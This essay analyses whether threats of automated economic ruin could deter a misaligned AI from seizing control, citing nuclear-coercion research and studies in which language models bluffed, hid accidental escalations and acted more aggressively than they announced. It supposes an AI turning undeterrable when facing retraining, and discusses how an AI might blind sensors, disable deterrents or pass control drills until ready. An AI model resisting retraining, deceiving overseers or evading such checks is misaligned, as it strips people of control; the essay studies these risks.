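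Marika Landau-Wells, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that the threat depends on what its target believes. A human target can ask himself what he might do in a rage. An AI would have to estimate this from evidence about people, and some of that evidence weakens the threat. In the Indian ultimatum games, responders rejected only about one offer in 24 when a year's income was at stake. If each step of a seizure carried a one-in-24 chance of provoking people to wreck the economy, the AI would take all ten. A gradual seizure might arouse even less anger, since few people feel humiliated when an AI buys a grid operator. But a clumsy step that killed someone could enrage millions at once.

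Some historical evidence supports the view that choice remains. Jacques Hymans's introduction to the roundtable cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's work on 1914, the standard example of a war that nobody controlled. Trachtenberg found that Germany's chancellor chose to let events take their course rather than losing control of them. This weakens the analogy with a climber's slip. But a leader who stops trying to prevent a disaster can be as dangerous to the other side as one who can no longer prevent it.

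### Whether nuclear brinkmanship has worked

*Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017), a chapter of a book on nuclear coercion, examines 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. It counts a threat as successful if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, and those without them 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, compared with 33% in all other cases. The gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant after Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, so the safest reading is that nuclear weapons did not help challengers, rather than that they made threats less likely to succeed.

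The chapter also tests whether nuclear weapons make countries more willing to take risks. Nuclear-armed challengers mounted a show of force in 78% of cases and other challengers in 74%, a difference too small to mean much. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because brinkmanship has serious drawbacks and leaders prefer to keep control, even when this means accepting a political defeat.

Kroenig (2013) argues instead that a country with more nuclear weapons than its opponent expects to suffer less in a war, so it can run a greater risk of one and is more likely to win a contest of resolve. He divided 20 crises into 52 pairings of a nuclear-armed country with an opponent and found that the side with more weapons was more likely to win. His later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that countries with more weapons than their opponents were over ten times more likely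 to achieve their basic goals.

The two camps criticised each other's data in an online exchange in 2013. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that the side with more weapons won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, no better than chance. The comparison with chance is unfair, because eight of the other ten crises had no winner, and by their own table the side with fewer weapons won alone only twice. Their better objection was that many of the crises counted as victories involved no coercion. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, for example, the United States sent warships and China did not attack. Kroenig complained that almost nothing predicts success in Sechser's data, and that some of the results imply that weaker countries are better at coercion, which he called bizarre.

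Neither study directly measures how well nuclear threats work, because both count many disputes in which nobody threatened to use nuclear weapons, as Downes and Glaser point out in *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024). They find only ten real nuclear compellent threats since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the confrontation over Cuba and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Ten cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and Japan surrendered only after two atomic bombs had fallen on its cities.

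Downes and Glaser also explain that a crude comparison of winners and losers can mislead, because countries that fear an opponent's arsenal tend to give way before a crisis starts, so those that stay in are unusually determined. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, find that having more weapons is associated with victory only when the two arsenals are of similar size. A country with a far smaller arsenal will normally back down early, unless backing down would threaten its existence. If it hasn't backed down, it is willing to raise the risk, which can deter a much stronger opponent. By analogy, an AI might have more to fear from people who expected extinction than from better-armed people who expected a comfortable life.

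The published version of Downes and Glaser's paper, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), still distinguishes between threats an opponent knew about when it entered a crisis and threats that surprise it. The opponent has already allowed for the first kind, but the second may change its mind, as the atomic bomb may have done in Japan. In a seizure carried out in steps, people who waited until after the AI's third step to reveal a hidden means of wrecking the economy might therefore stop the fourth, but the secret would have done nothing to prevent the first three.

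Scholars still disagree, and Logan's *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022) notes that statistical studies of the question conflict. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that believers in nuclear superiority use historical evidence selectively. Much of the argument is about compellence, but a threat to prevent a seizure is deterrence, and Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons can be useful for that. Their finding that leaders with nuclear weapons have often refused to let events slip partly out of their control, even when they were losing, is harder to set aside, because people who hoped to deter an AI in this way would have to do that to their own economy on purpose.

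## Experiments on automated and nuclear threats

There are hardly any historical cases of a government using an automated nuclear threat to get its way. Khrushchev's claim about automatic rockets comes closest, but it was never tested. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments. Some researchers ask people how they would respond to such a threat, and others have AI language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states.

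### A threat that a computer would carry out

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a machine controls the weapons. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

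Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO did not. They also said whether Britain should help cross the line.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they surveyed 800 members of the public, each of whom read one of the two nuclear threats. In February 2024 they surveyed about 1,060 more. For this second survey they cut the sentences that stated outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because those sentences might have exaggerated the contrast between the threats. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), who read both threats in random order.

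| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

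In the first survey, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11% of those who read the other threat. But between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to Britain's treaty obligation to defend Estonia and to a suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

In the illustrative game, a 12-point gain in credibility would change an AI's decision only if the AI already put the threat's credibility between 54% and two thirds. Automation might therefore make a threat effective if it was already nearly credible enough, but it would not do so for a weak threat.

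An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), *Out of the Loop*, also reports responses to a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat under Putin's control and 39.1% after the automated one. Most of the small rise therefore came from making the threat explicit, which people who want to deter an AI could do without building a machine.

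Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted that automation would harm Russia's interests by making the British public see Russia as more dangerous, want more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly. The first survey found no significant difference on any of these. Their explanation is that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed opinion close to its limit, and the earlier paper does show that explicit threats moved all three measures compared with the vague warning.

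Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of accidents might help the threatener, because a nervous target may be more willing to back down. That works only if backing down makes an accident less likely. A machine for wrecking an economy would have to stay on while the AI was trading peacefully, so it could go off even if the AI behaved well. An extra 13-point chance of such an accident would reduce the value of trade to the AI from 40 to about 36 and raise the credibility needed to deter it from 67% to 71%. This would cancel about a third of the 12-point gain.

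### Why the MPs backed down

The MPs thought both threats about equally likely to be carried out, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. The MPs may have been less sure how likely the computer was to carry out its threat, since the technology is new and nobody can reason with it. That uncertainty may have made them more cautious because the worst outcome was nuclear war. Or they may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down if they could say they had faced an unprecedented machine.

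Neither explanation applies easily to an AI. An AI that cares only about its average payoff would gain nothing by playing safe in this way. At a credibility of 39%, seizure is worth about 65 to it, and that value doesn't change if the AI thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 19% or 59%. It would also have no voters to satisfy. An AI that strongly disliked uncertainty might behave more like the MPs, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

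The result from the public is more relevant to the AI case because it concerns belief, but the MPs, who are closer to real decisions, did not share that belief. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public, though they add that the average MP is far from an expert. They also suggest that MPs may have more faith in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system, which would explain why automation did not make them more afraid of accidents.

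### Doubts that the experiment removed

In both versions, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the agencies had also confirmed that the system was switched on. This was a reasonable way to compare two strong threats, but it left out the hardest part of making an automated threat work, which is convincing a real target that the machine exists.

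A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), explains why it would be difficult for a government to convince others that it has automated its weapons. A government is unlikely to publish the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions, so others may doubt that they have done so. And if automated threats work, a government has a reason to pretend that it has automated its weapons when it hasn't. A public announcement might help, because a leader caught lying would be embarrassed. Evidence gathered by spies might also help.

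Schwartz and Horowitz add that a target might back down even if it thought there was only a reasonable chance that the system was real. That is plausible, but their surveys did not vary how sure respondents were of this. If the effect shrinks in proportion to belief, a target that thought the system had a 50% chance of being real would raise its estimate by 6 points instead of 12. Schwartz and Horowitz call the shifts they found "meaningful but modest".

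Survey respondents also have nothing at stake, like players in an ultimatum game with imaginary money, and people imagining a war in 2030 may misjudge what they would do in one. However, the scenario may be a hard test, because Russia was using the threat to protect a conquest, whereas people threatening to wreck their economy would be defending what they already had. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that defenders of the status quo tend to be more determined.

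A capable target might also attack the machine instead of giving in to the threat. The earlier Schwartz and Horowitz paper describes war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who had a secret way to hack into their opponent's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that advantage went on to launch a nuclear attack.

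### Language models as nuclear leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), AI systems made and received the threats, whereas people were the targets in all of the experiments above. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One power had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

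On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides chose their actions at the same time. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

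In 12 of the games, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. In one, the side that held more territory after 15 turns would win all of a region's rare minerals. The other nine games had no such deadline and could last up to 40 turns. Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the computer had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more aggressive. That model was told about the accident, but its opponent was not.

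Nuclear threats seldom made opponents de-escalate. Opponents chose a less aggressive action after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. They de-escalated after 77 of 285 explicit warnings (27%) of the form "if you do this, I will do that". No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, withdrawing or surrendering. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

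Some accounts of the study misstate what the 25% measures. King's College London's summary, *shall we play a game*, gives it as the rate at which opponents de-escalated after tactical nuclear use, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) also reports it as the response to nuclear use. In the paper, the 25% covers responses to all nuclear-level actions. For tactical strikes and anything more aggressive, Payne gives 18% in one place and 4 out of 28, or 14%, in another.

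All these figures measure retreat, which is a demanding test of deterrence. If a threat stopped a model from launching a nuclear strike but didn't make it retreat, the threat worked, yet Payne's measure counts it as a failure. A fair test would also compare the 25% with how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had made a nuclear threat, a rate Payne does not report.

### A game that rewarded escalation

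The rules make the models' refusal to give ground less surprising. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no outcome matched the trade in the illustrative game, where both sides do reasonably well. A model that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory. Threats against cities also gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the scoring favoured using one.

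Carrying out the ultimate threat wasn't necessarily self-destructive either. Both sides lost forces in nuclear combat, but the game ended in mutual destruction only if both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A side that launched such an attack alone could win, whereas humans can't win anything by wrecking their own economy.

The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, Payne told both leaders that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. In another, he wrote that defeat would mean the end of the regime and that all options must be considered. He also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, cunning and willing to take risks. Every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role, so these descriptions don't fully explain the models' behavior. But a model that behaves recklessly when asked to play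 a reckless leader is partly following instructions.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only make an action more aggressive. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a milder action and an accident escalated it. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The critique also objects that Payne's totals count the accidental escalations as if the models had chosen them.

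Much of the press coverage featured Payne's finding that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. That total covers every action from a tactical strike upwards, including two that were only threats or preparations to destroy cities. According to the critique, even the most aggressive model took actions in this range at most 11% of the time. Both figures can be right because a game with many turns counts towards the 95% even if such an action occurs only once.

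### Deadlines, credibility and accidents

The effect of deadlines is more relevant to deterring an AI. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, mostly because it held back while they advanced. With a deadline, it won six of eight. It took tactical nuclear action or escalated further in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. At the end of the contest over minerals, its reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the different stories that came with them, but the change was large.

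An AI could face a deadline too. Suppose it expects its developers to retrain it next month, after which it will no longer pursue its present goals. Trade might then be worth 20 to it instead of 40, and the threat to wreck the economy would need a credibility of 89% to deter it. If trade were worth only 10, no threat would be enough. An AI that had behaved well for years might therefore become impossible to deter once it learned of the deadline.

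Payne also argues that threats can be too believable. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, but they escalated to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh. He calls this a credibility trap, in which confidence about the opponent encouraged both sides to attack. But this was a single game. In a different scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible, played for the full 40 turns and never went beyond the mildest nuclear warning.

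The contrast suggests that it matters what a player is credible about. GPT-5.2 usually did what it said, but it usually signaled restraint, so more aggressive opponents learned that they could push it around. Similarly, humans who reliably kept small promises to an AI might convince it that they were honest, but not that they would wreck their economy.

An AI's honesty over small matters may be just as poor a guide to its honesty when the stakes are high. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at the lower levels of the conflict, but at the highest levels they were more aggressive than announced 60% of the time. Payne told Axios he was surprised by how well the models understood deception. These results suggest that an AI's record in ordinary trade is weak evidence that it would keep a promise to give people comfortable lives after seizing power.

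Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne had prompted them to consider doing so. Some reasoned that keeping quiet could help them. GPT-5.2, for example, reasoned that one of its accidents might make the other side believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Opponents tended to read accidents as deliberate aggression. The same misreading could make it dangerous to use Schelling's threats that leave something to chance against an AI. If a nervous operator blacked out a city by mistake, the AI might conclude that humans had decided to attack.

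### A larger test with different results

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put simpler questions to more models. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on whether to escalate a crisis. Eight models advised a named country by choosing from a fixed list of options. They included GPT-5.2, which was also in Payne's study, and some models newer than the other two in that study. The models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

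In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. They recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. Three of the eight models became more likely to choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when added sentences said the country's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The largest increase was about 8 percentage points, and GPT-5.2's was about 4.

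The gap between this and Payne's results shows how much the results depend on the test. A model that answers one question has no opponent to beat, no earlier losses to recover, and only one chance, rather than dozens, to choose a nuclear weapon. Neither format is obviously closer to how an AI would behave in a real seizure. The longer games let a conflict develop, while the benchmark provides far more data and puts less pressure on the model to win.

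A fixed list of options can also prevent a model from giving the answer it would otherwise give. In a small sample of questions, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the options. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation instead. Payne's models never made a concession, but that doesn't show that they would reject a bargain in which both sides gave something up.

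The answers also varied between attempts. All five attempts at the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Some of this variation comes from the settings, which left some randomness in the answers, but it still weakens the assumption that many copies of one AI will act as a single player. For example, a threat might make each copy 90% likely to leave the economy alone. If ten copies decide independently and any one of them can start seizing it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

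Earlier studies had found similar instability. Jensen and colleagues report that Shrivastava and colleagues found that a model's decision could change when a military crisis was reworded or simply run again. They also report Touchent's finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In war games that Rivera and colleagues ran between invented countries, most models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China.

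### Playing a leader with nothing to lose

All these models were role-playing. In the benchmark, they chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers examined closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models seem to have drawn on what they knew about each country, so these results are weak evidence of what an AI would do to protect its own goals.

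GPT-5.2 lost nothing real when its simulated government fell, whereas a misaligned AI that tried to seize power would risk the resources it wanted and perhaps its own existence. It might therefore be more cautious than a model in a game, or more determined. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested, as he expected, and he regards 21 games as enough to reveal major patterns but not to establish all of them with confidence. His results are good evidence that language models can bluff, misread accidents and change their behaviour sharply under a deadline, but weak evidence about how often threats would deter a future AI.

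None of these experiments gave a model the choice between trading with people and seizing an economy that those people had threatened to wreck. Researchers could offer that choice with the payoffs from the illustrative game, vary the credibility of the threat and see whether the model switches to trade when credibility reaches around two thirds. Switching there would at least show that the model could do the arithmetic, but it might still act differently if it had real goals at stake or had decided beforehand never to give in to threats.

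## What an automatic deterrent against an AI would need

Kahn's tests for a deterrent assumed that setting it off would hurt the enemy and that the attack triggering it would be unmistakable. Neither assumption is safe when the enemy is an AI. A system that automatically wrecked the economy after a seizure would have to meet four conditions. The AI must be worse off with a ruined economy than it would be by trading. It must believe that the system exists and works. The system must be able to tell a seizure from ordinary business, and people must keep it out of the AI's reach. Such a system might still not be worth having if it went off by mistake too often. The conditions also assume that the AI responds to threats, which some AIs might refuse to do on principle.

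### Ruins that the AI cannot use

If the AI could get 35 from the ruins instead of 10, the threat would need a credibility of 60/65, about 92%, and at 40 or more it could not deter the AI. Whether the threat works therefore depends heavily on how much the AI needs power stations, chip plants and the people who run them.

Governments usually threaten things that belong to the enemy. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, and that its data centres may be in human cities. People may be able to hurt it only by destroying things they also need.

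AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI which killed everyone would probably doom itself. Its data centres run on electricity from grids that people operate and repair. Its chips wear out in about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key companies at each step, scattered around the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, who teach it through apprenticeship, so even other companies struggle to copy it.

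One objection is that a very capable AI could work all this out for itself. Perhaps it could, but it could be confident only after testing its skills, and people would notice an AI practising chipmaking much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also force or persuade the engineers to work for it, but it would need nearly all of them, and they are numerous and scattered. Another objection is that the AI might not care about its own survival. In that case it would also have less reason to kill everyone for power, although AI Impacts grants that murder-suicide happens among humans.

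This is a good argument against sudden extermination but a much weaker one against seizure, because an AI that took over the economy could keep the engineers at work. While the AI needs people, the ruins are worth little to it, but it also has a reason to treat people well, which makes their threat to retaliate hard to believe. An automatic system would therefore add most to a human promise to retaliate during this period.

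An AI may not need people for long. *AI Takeover Failsafes*, a personal web page that lists 16 ways to stop a takeover, treats robotic upkeep of energy and supply chains as the critical threshold and puts it 10 to 20 years away. It puts fully automated chip plants further off, because chipmaking requires extreme precision and specialised gases. No calculation supports these guesses, and they could be too long if AI helps to design robots. An AI also would not need to master everything at once. If its robots could run power stations, it could spend the five to seven years before its chips wore out learning to make new ones. A reader of the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI obviously needs people for more than zero days, but complained that the post makes little effort to look for ways around the problem as an AI would.

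*Lessons from the Cold War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens an AI's dependence on people to mutual assured destruction, with the advantage that nobody has to retaliate, since the AI's machines would eventually stop if people disappeared. It expects this dependence to end once AI controls enough infrastructure and robots, unless people deliberately maintain it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that retaliation cannot coerce an uncontrolled AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. That is probably right about an AI that no longer needs people, but it does not follow for one that still needs a power grid run by people, because such an AI has something to lose and can work out how much.

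The AI's patience matters as much as its robots. Suppose the ruins are worth nothing to the AI until it finishes rebuilding, and the full 100 after that. If it discounts the future at a fixed annual rate, their value today depends on how long rebuilding takes.

| Yearly discount rate | Rebuilding time that makes the ruins worth 40 | Rebuilding time that makes the ruins worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 years | 22 years |
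| 5% | 18 years | 45 years |
| 1% | 91 years | 229 years |

An AI that discounts at 1% a year would not be deterred by damage it could repair within 91 years. Most modern wars and disasters did less lasting harm than that. If the damage also carried an even chance that the AI would never restart, 23 years of rebuilding would be enough to bring the value of the ruins to the AI below 40, even at the 1% rate. A threat meant to deter a patient AI therefore has to endanger its survival as well as delay it.

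Rivalry between AIs could weaken the threat even if ruin would hurt all of them. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two developers racing to build a powerful AI. The winner takes everything, and a disaster harms both no matter who causes it. Since each might suffer the disaster whether it waits or not, the harm cancels out of the decision, and a bigger disaster doesn't slow the race. Tan's players are developers, so this is only an analogy, but competing AIs might reason the same way. At a credibility of 80%, seizure is worth 28 to an AI. If it waits and a rival seizes first, it gets 10 if the system works and, we assume, nothing if it doesn't, which averages 8. It does better to seize once it sees more than a 37.5% chance of a rival going first.

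The harm doesn't cancel out completely in this game, because an AI that waits may still get to trade. An AI that was certain the system would work would wait if there was any chance that its rivals would too. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a large enough shared disaster can stop both sides from starting a race. A deterrent might therefore work better if people set it up before the AIs began to compete.

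### Making the AI believe in it

Goldstein borrows a standard model from the study of war, in which two sides dispute a pot of resources. Fighting gives each a chance of winning the pot but destroys part of it, so some division leaves both better off than fighting, provided they agree about the odds and trust each other to keep the bargain. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each expects 40% from fighting, so both should prefer an equal split.

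Disagreement about the odds of winning a conflict can make a deal impossible. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, humans think they have a 70% chance, and both expect fighting to destroy 20% of the pot. The AI will then want at least 64% of the original pot and humans at least 56%, which is more than 100% in total. A device that raised the destruction to 60% would lower these demands to 32% and 28%, leaving plenty of room for a deal. But if only the humans believe in the device, it will lower their demand to 28% and leave the AI's at 64%.

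Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a conflict from its test scores, and there is no earlier conflict of this kind to learn from. AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations and may analyse evidence very differently from people. People may be overconfident because many of them don't think of AIs as agents. Both sides also have a reason to bluff. Most of this concerns how humans might misjudge an AI's strength. With an automatic deterrent, the AI has to judge a human-built machine that has never been used, and people have to guess what the AI will conclude.

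Evidence that convinces the AI can also help it to disable the system, and these invented figures show how the two effects might combine.

| What people reveal | AI's belief that the system is real | AI's chance of disabling it | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| An announcement | 50% | 5% | 48% |
| A supervised inspection | 95% | 20% | 76% |
| The complete design | 99% | 40% | 59% |

Only the inspection passes the two-thirds threshold. If the AI were better at disabling things, all three could fall below it, and no amount of openness would help.

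Writers disagree about how much harm publicity does. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that people already train AI on their methods for detecting malicious behaviour and their public discussions of how to counter it, which is like giving an adversary the war plans. *Strategies to prevent AI annihilation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that an AI clever enough to matter would think of any such plan anyway. That is a fair point about the general idea, but it doesn't justify publishing where the equipment is or how it works.

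The same post describes a way to reveal a system while hiding its parts. People would implant switches in a random selection of the population. If the carriers died in a way that is rare in normal life but likely in an AI attack, the switches would set off nuclear bombs or pulse weapons. The AI would know about the scheme but not who carried a switch. Inspections could also rely on sampling. People could build ten separate devices, let the AI choose three to examine, and retire those three. If five of the ten were fakes, the chance of the AI picking three real ones would be only about 8%, so three good results would be fairly convincing, and the AI would not have seen any of the devices still in service. It might, however, learn enough about the design from three devices to defeat the other seven.

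People could also try to measure what the AI believes. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes this for a different kind of deterrent, a worldview in which AIs live in a simulation and harming humanity could lead an unseen observer to end the simulation. The deterrent's strength depends on how much credence an AI gives this worldview, so the proposed experiments measure that directly. But an AI that had read about a real device might not answer honestly. It could hide its doubts so that nobody tried to remove them, or fake doubts so that people showed it more of the design.

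The AI must also keep believing in the threat as its own abilities improve. A model trained with more data and computing power sometimes has abilities its predecessor lacked entirely. An AI that was certain one month that the device would work might see a 35% chance of disabling it the next, and the threat's credibility would fall from 100% to 65%, just below the threshold. Goldstein notes that sudden shifts in power are more likely to cause war than gradual ones, because the two sides have less time to adjust their bargain.

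A negotiated agreement to build the device would be hard to reach for a related reason. Goldstein discusses a bargain in which an AI agrees to have an off-switch. Accepting would make the AI less powerful, so humans could demand more of it later, and the AI has no obvious compromise to offer instead. Agreeing to an automatic deterrent would put it in the same position. The AI might prefer to stop construction, much as Israel attacked Iraq's reactor in 1981 rather than wait to bargain with a nuclear-armed Iraq.

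### Telling a seizure from a choice

Perimeter's sensors only had to recognise nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake. No instrument can recognise a seizure of control so easily, because whether one has happened depends on who controls the economy, how they came to control it and whether anybody could take it back. An AI could send the same instructions to the same power stations whether it runs the grid because a parliament voted for it or because it deceived the parliament.

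A dispute in November 2026 illustrates the difficulty. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills cited chief executive Dario Amodei's past remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI, and his 2024 essay describing a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

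Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which published the original report, stood by it.

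Amodei's distinction is useful in a political argument, but it would be hard to build into a trigger. Scheduling a port's freight, balancing a power grid and setting the price of electricity are all tasks, but an AI that performed enough of them would have a good deal of power over society, even if nobody had asked it to govern. The dispute was only about what people should choose, but a sensor that measured only how much of the economy AI was running could not distinguish power that people had chosen to give it from power it had taken by deceit.

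An automatic deterrent triggered by a fixed limit on AI's share of the economy would be dangerous. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on long-term strategy, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball opposes that future and said people accept it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If they are right that it is coming, the deterrent would eventually wreck the economy even though nobody had seized it.

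People could also lose control without an AI planning anything. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) calls this slow capture. Over several years, people come to depend on AI in one sector after another, their own skills fade, and oversight becomes largely nominal. He classes it as an accident. A threat cannot deter an accident, so a system that responded to slow capture would cause damage without any deterrent benefit. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Such people could hardly confirm whether an AI had seized control.

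Goldstein, drawing on Schelling, argues that wars stay limited partly because both sides recognise conspicuous lines, such as a shoreline or the first use of a nuclear weapon. Such lines work best when they mean something similar to each side, and he thinks many would be missing in a conflict with AI. One of his remedies is to create lines deliberately by publishing a list of penalties in advance, an idea the physicist Leo Szilard put forward in 1955. With a published list, the AI would at least know what not to do. But the list would still need a clear entry for "seizure", and the AI could look for actions that would benefit it and that the list had left out.

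States face a similar difficulty with each other. Under a proposal called MAIM, they would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the forbidden steps in AI development are unclear and hard to monitor. States could at least investigate for a while and argue about the evidence, whereas an automatic system has to apply whatever rule its builders gave it.

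Simpler triggers miss many of the cases that matter. The implanted switches respond to mass death, which is hard to mistake for delegation. They could help against a sudden massacre that left nobody to retaliate, but an AI that kept people alive would never set them off. In a short forum exchange, *Mutual assured destruction used against AGI*, somebody suggests stationing astronauts on an asteroid with orders to destroy everything on Earth if Earth's lights go out, and the reply is that the AI could keep the lights on.

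A more promising test is whether people can take control back. They could reclaim a randomly chosen power station every month and run it by hand for a day. If the AI refused to let go, that would be much clearer evidence of a seizure than its share of the economy. But the AI could cooperate with every drill until it was ready to refuse them all at once, so the test would detect a seizure late, though perhaps not too late for an automatic deterrent to respond. People could also look for signs of a plan in the AI's reasoning and actions, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

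Combining several tests helps, up to a point. Suppose a system has three sensors, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, and the AI has a 20% chance of blinding each one. The results depend on how many sensors must agree before the system acts.

| Sensors that must agree | Yearly chance of a false trigger | AI's chance of blinding the system |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 0.03% | 10% |
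| All three | 0.0001% | 49% |

If the sensors fail independently, requiring all three to agree lowers the threat's credibility to 51%, and the AI need only blind one of them to prevent the trigger. Requiring two looks like a good compromise under the same assumption, with a credibility of about 90% and very few false triggers. But a faulty software update could give all three the same false alarm, and a well-planned deception could blind them all.

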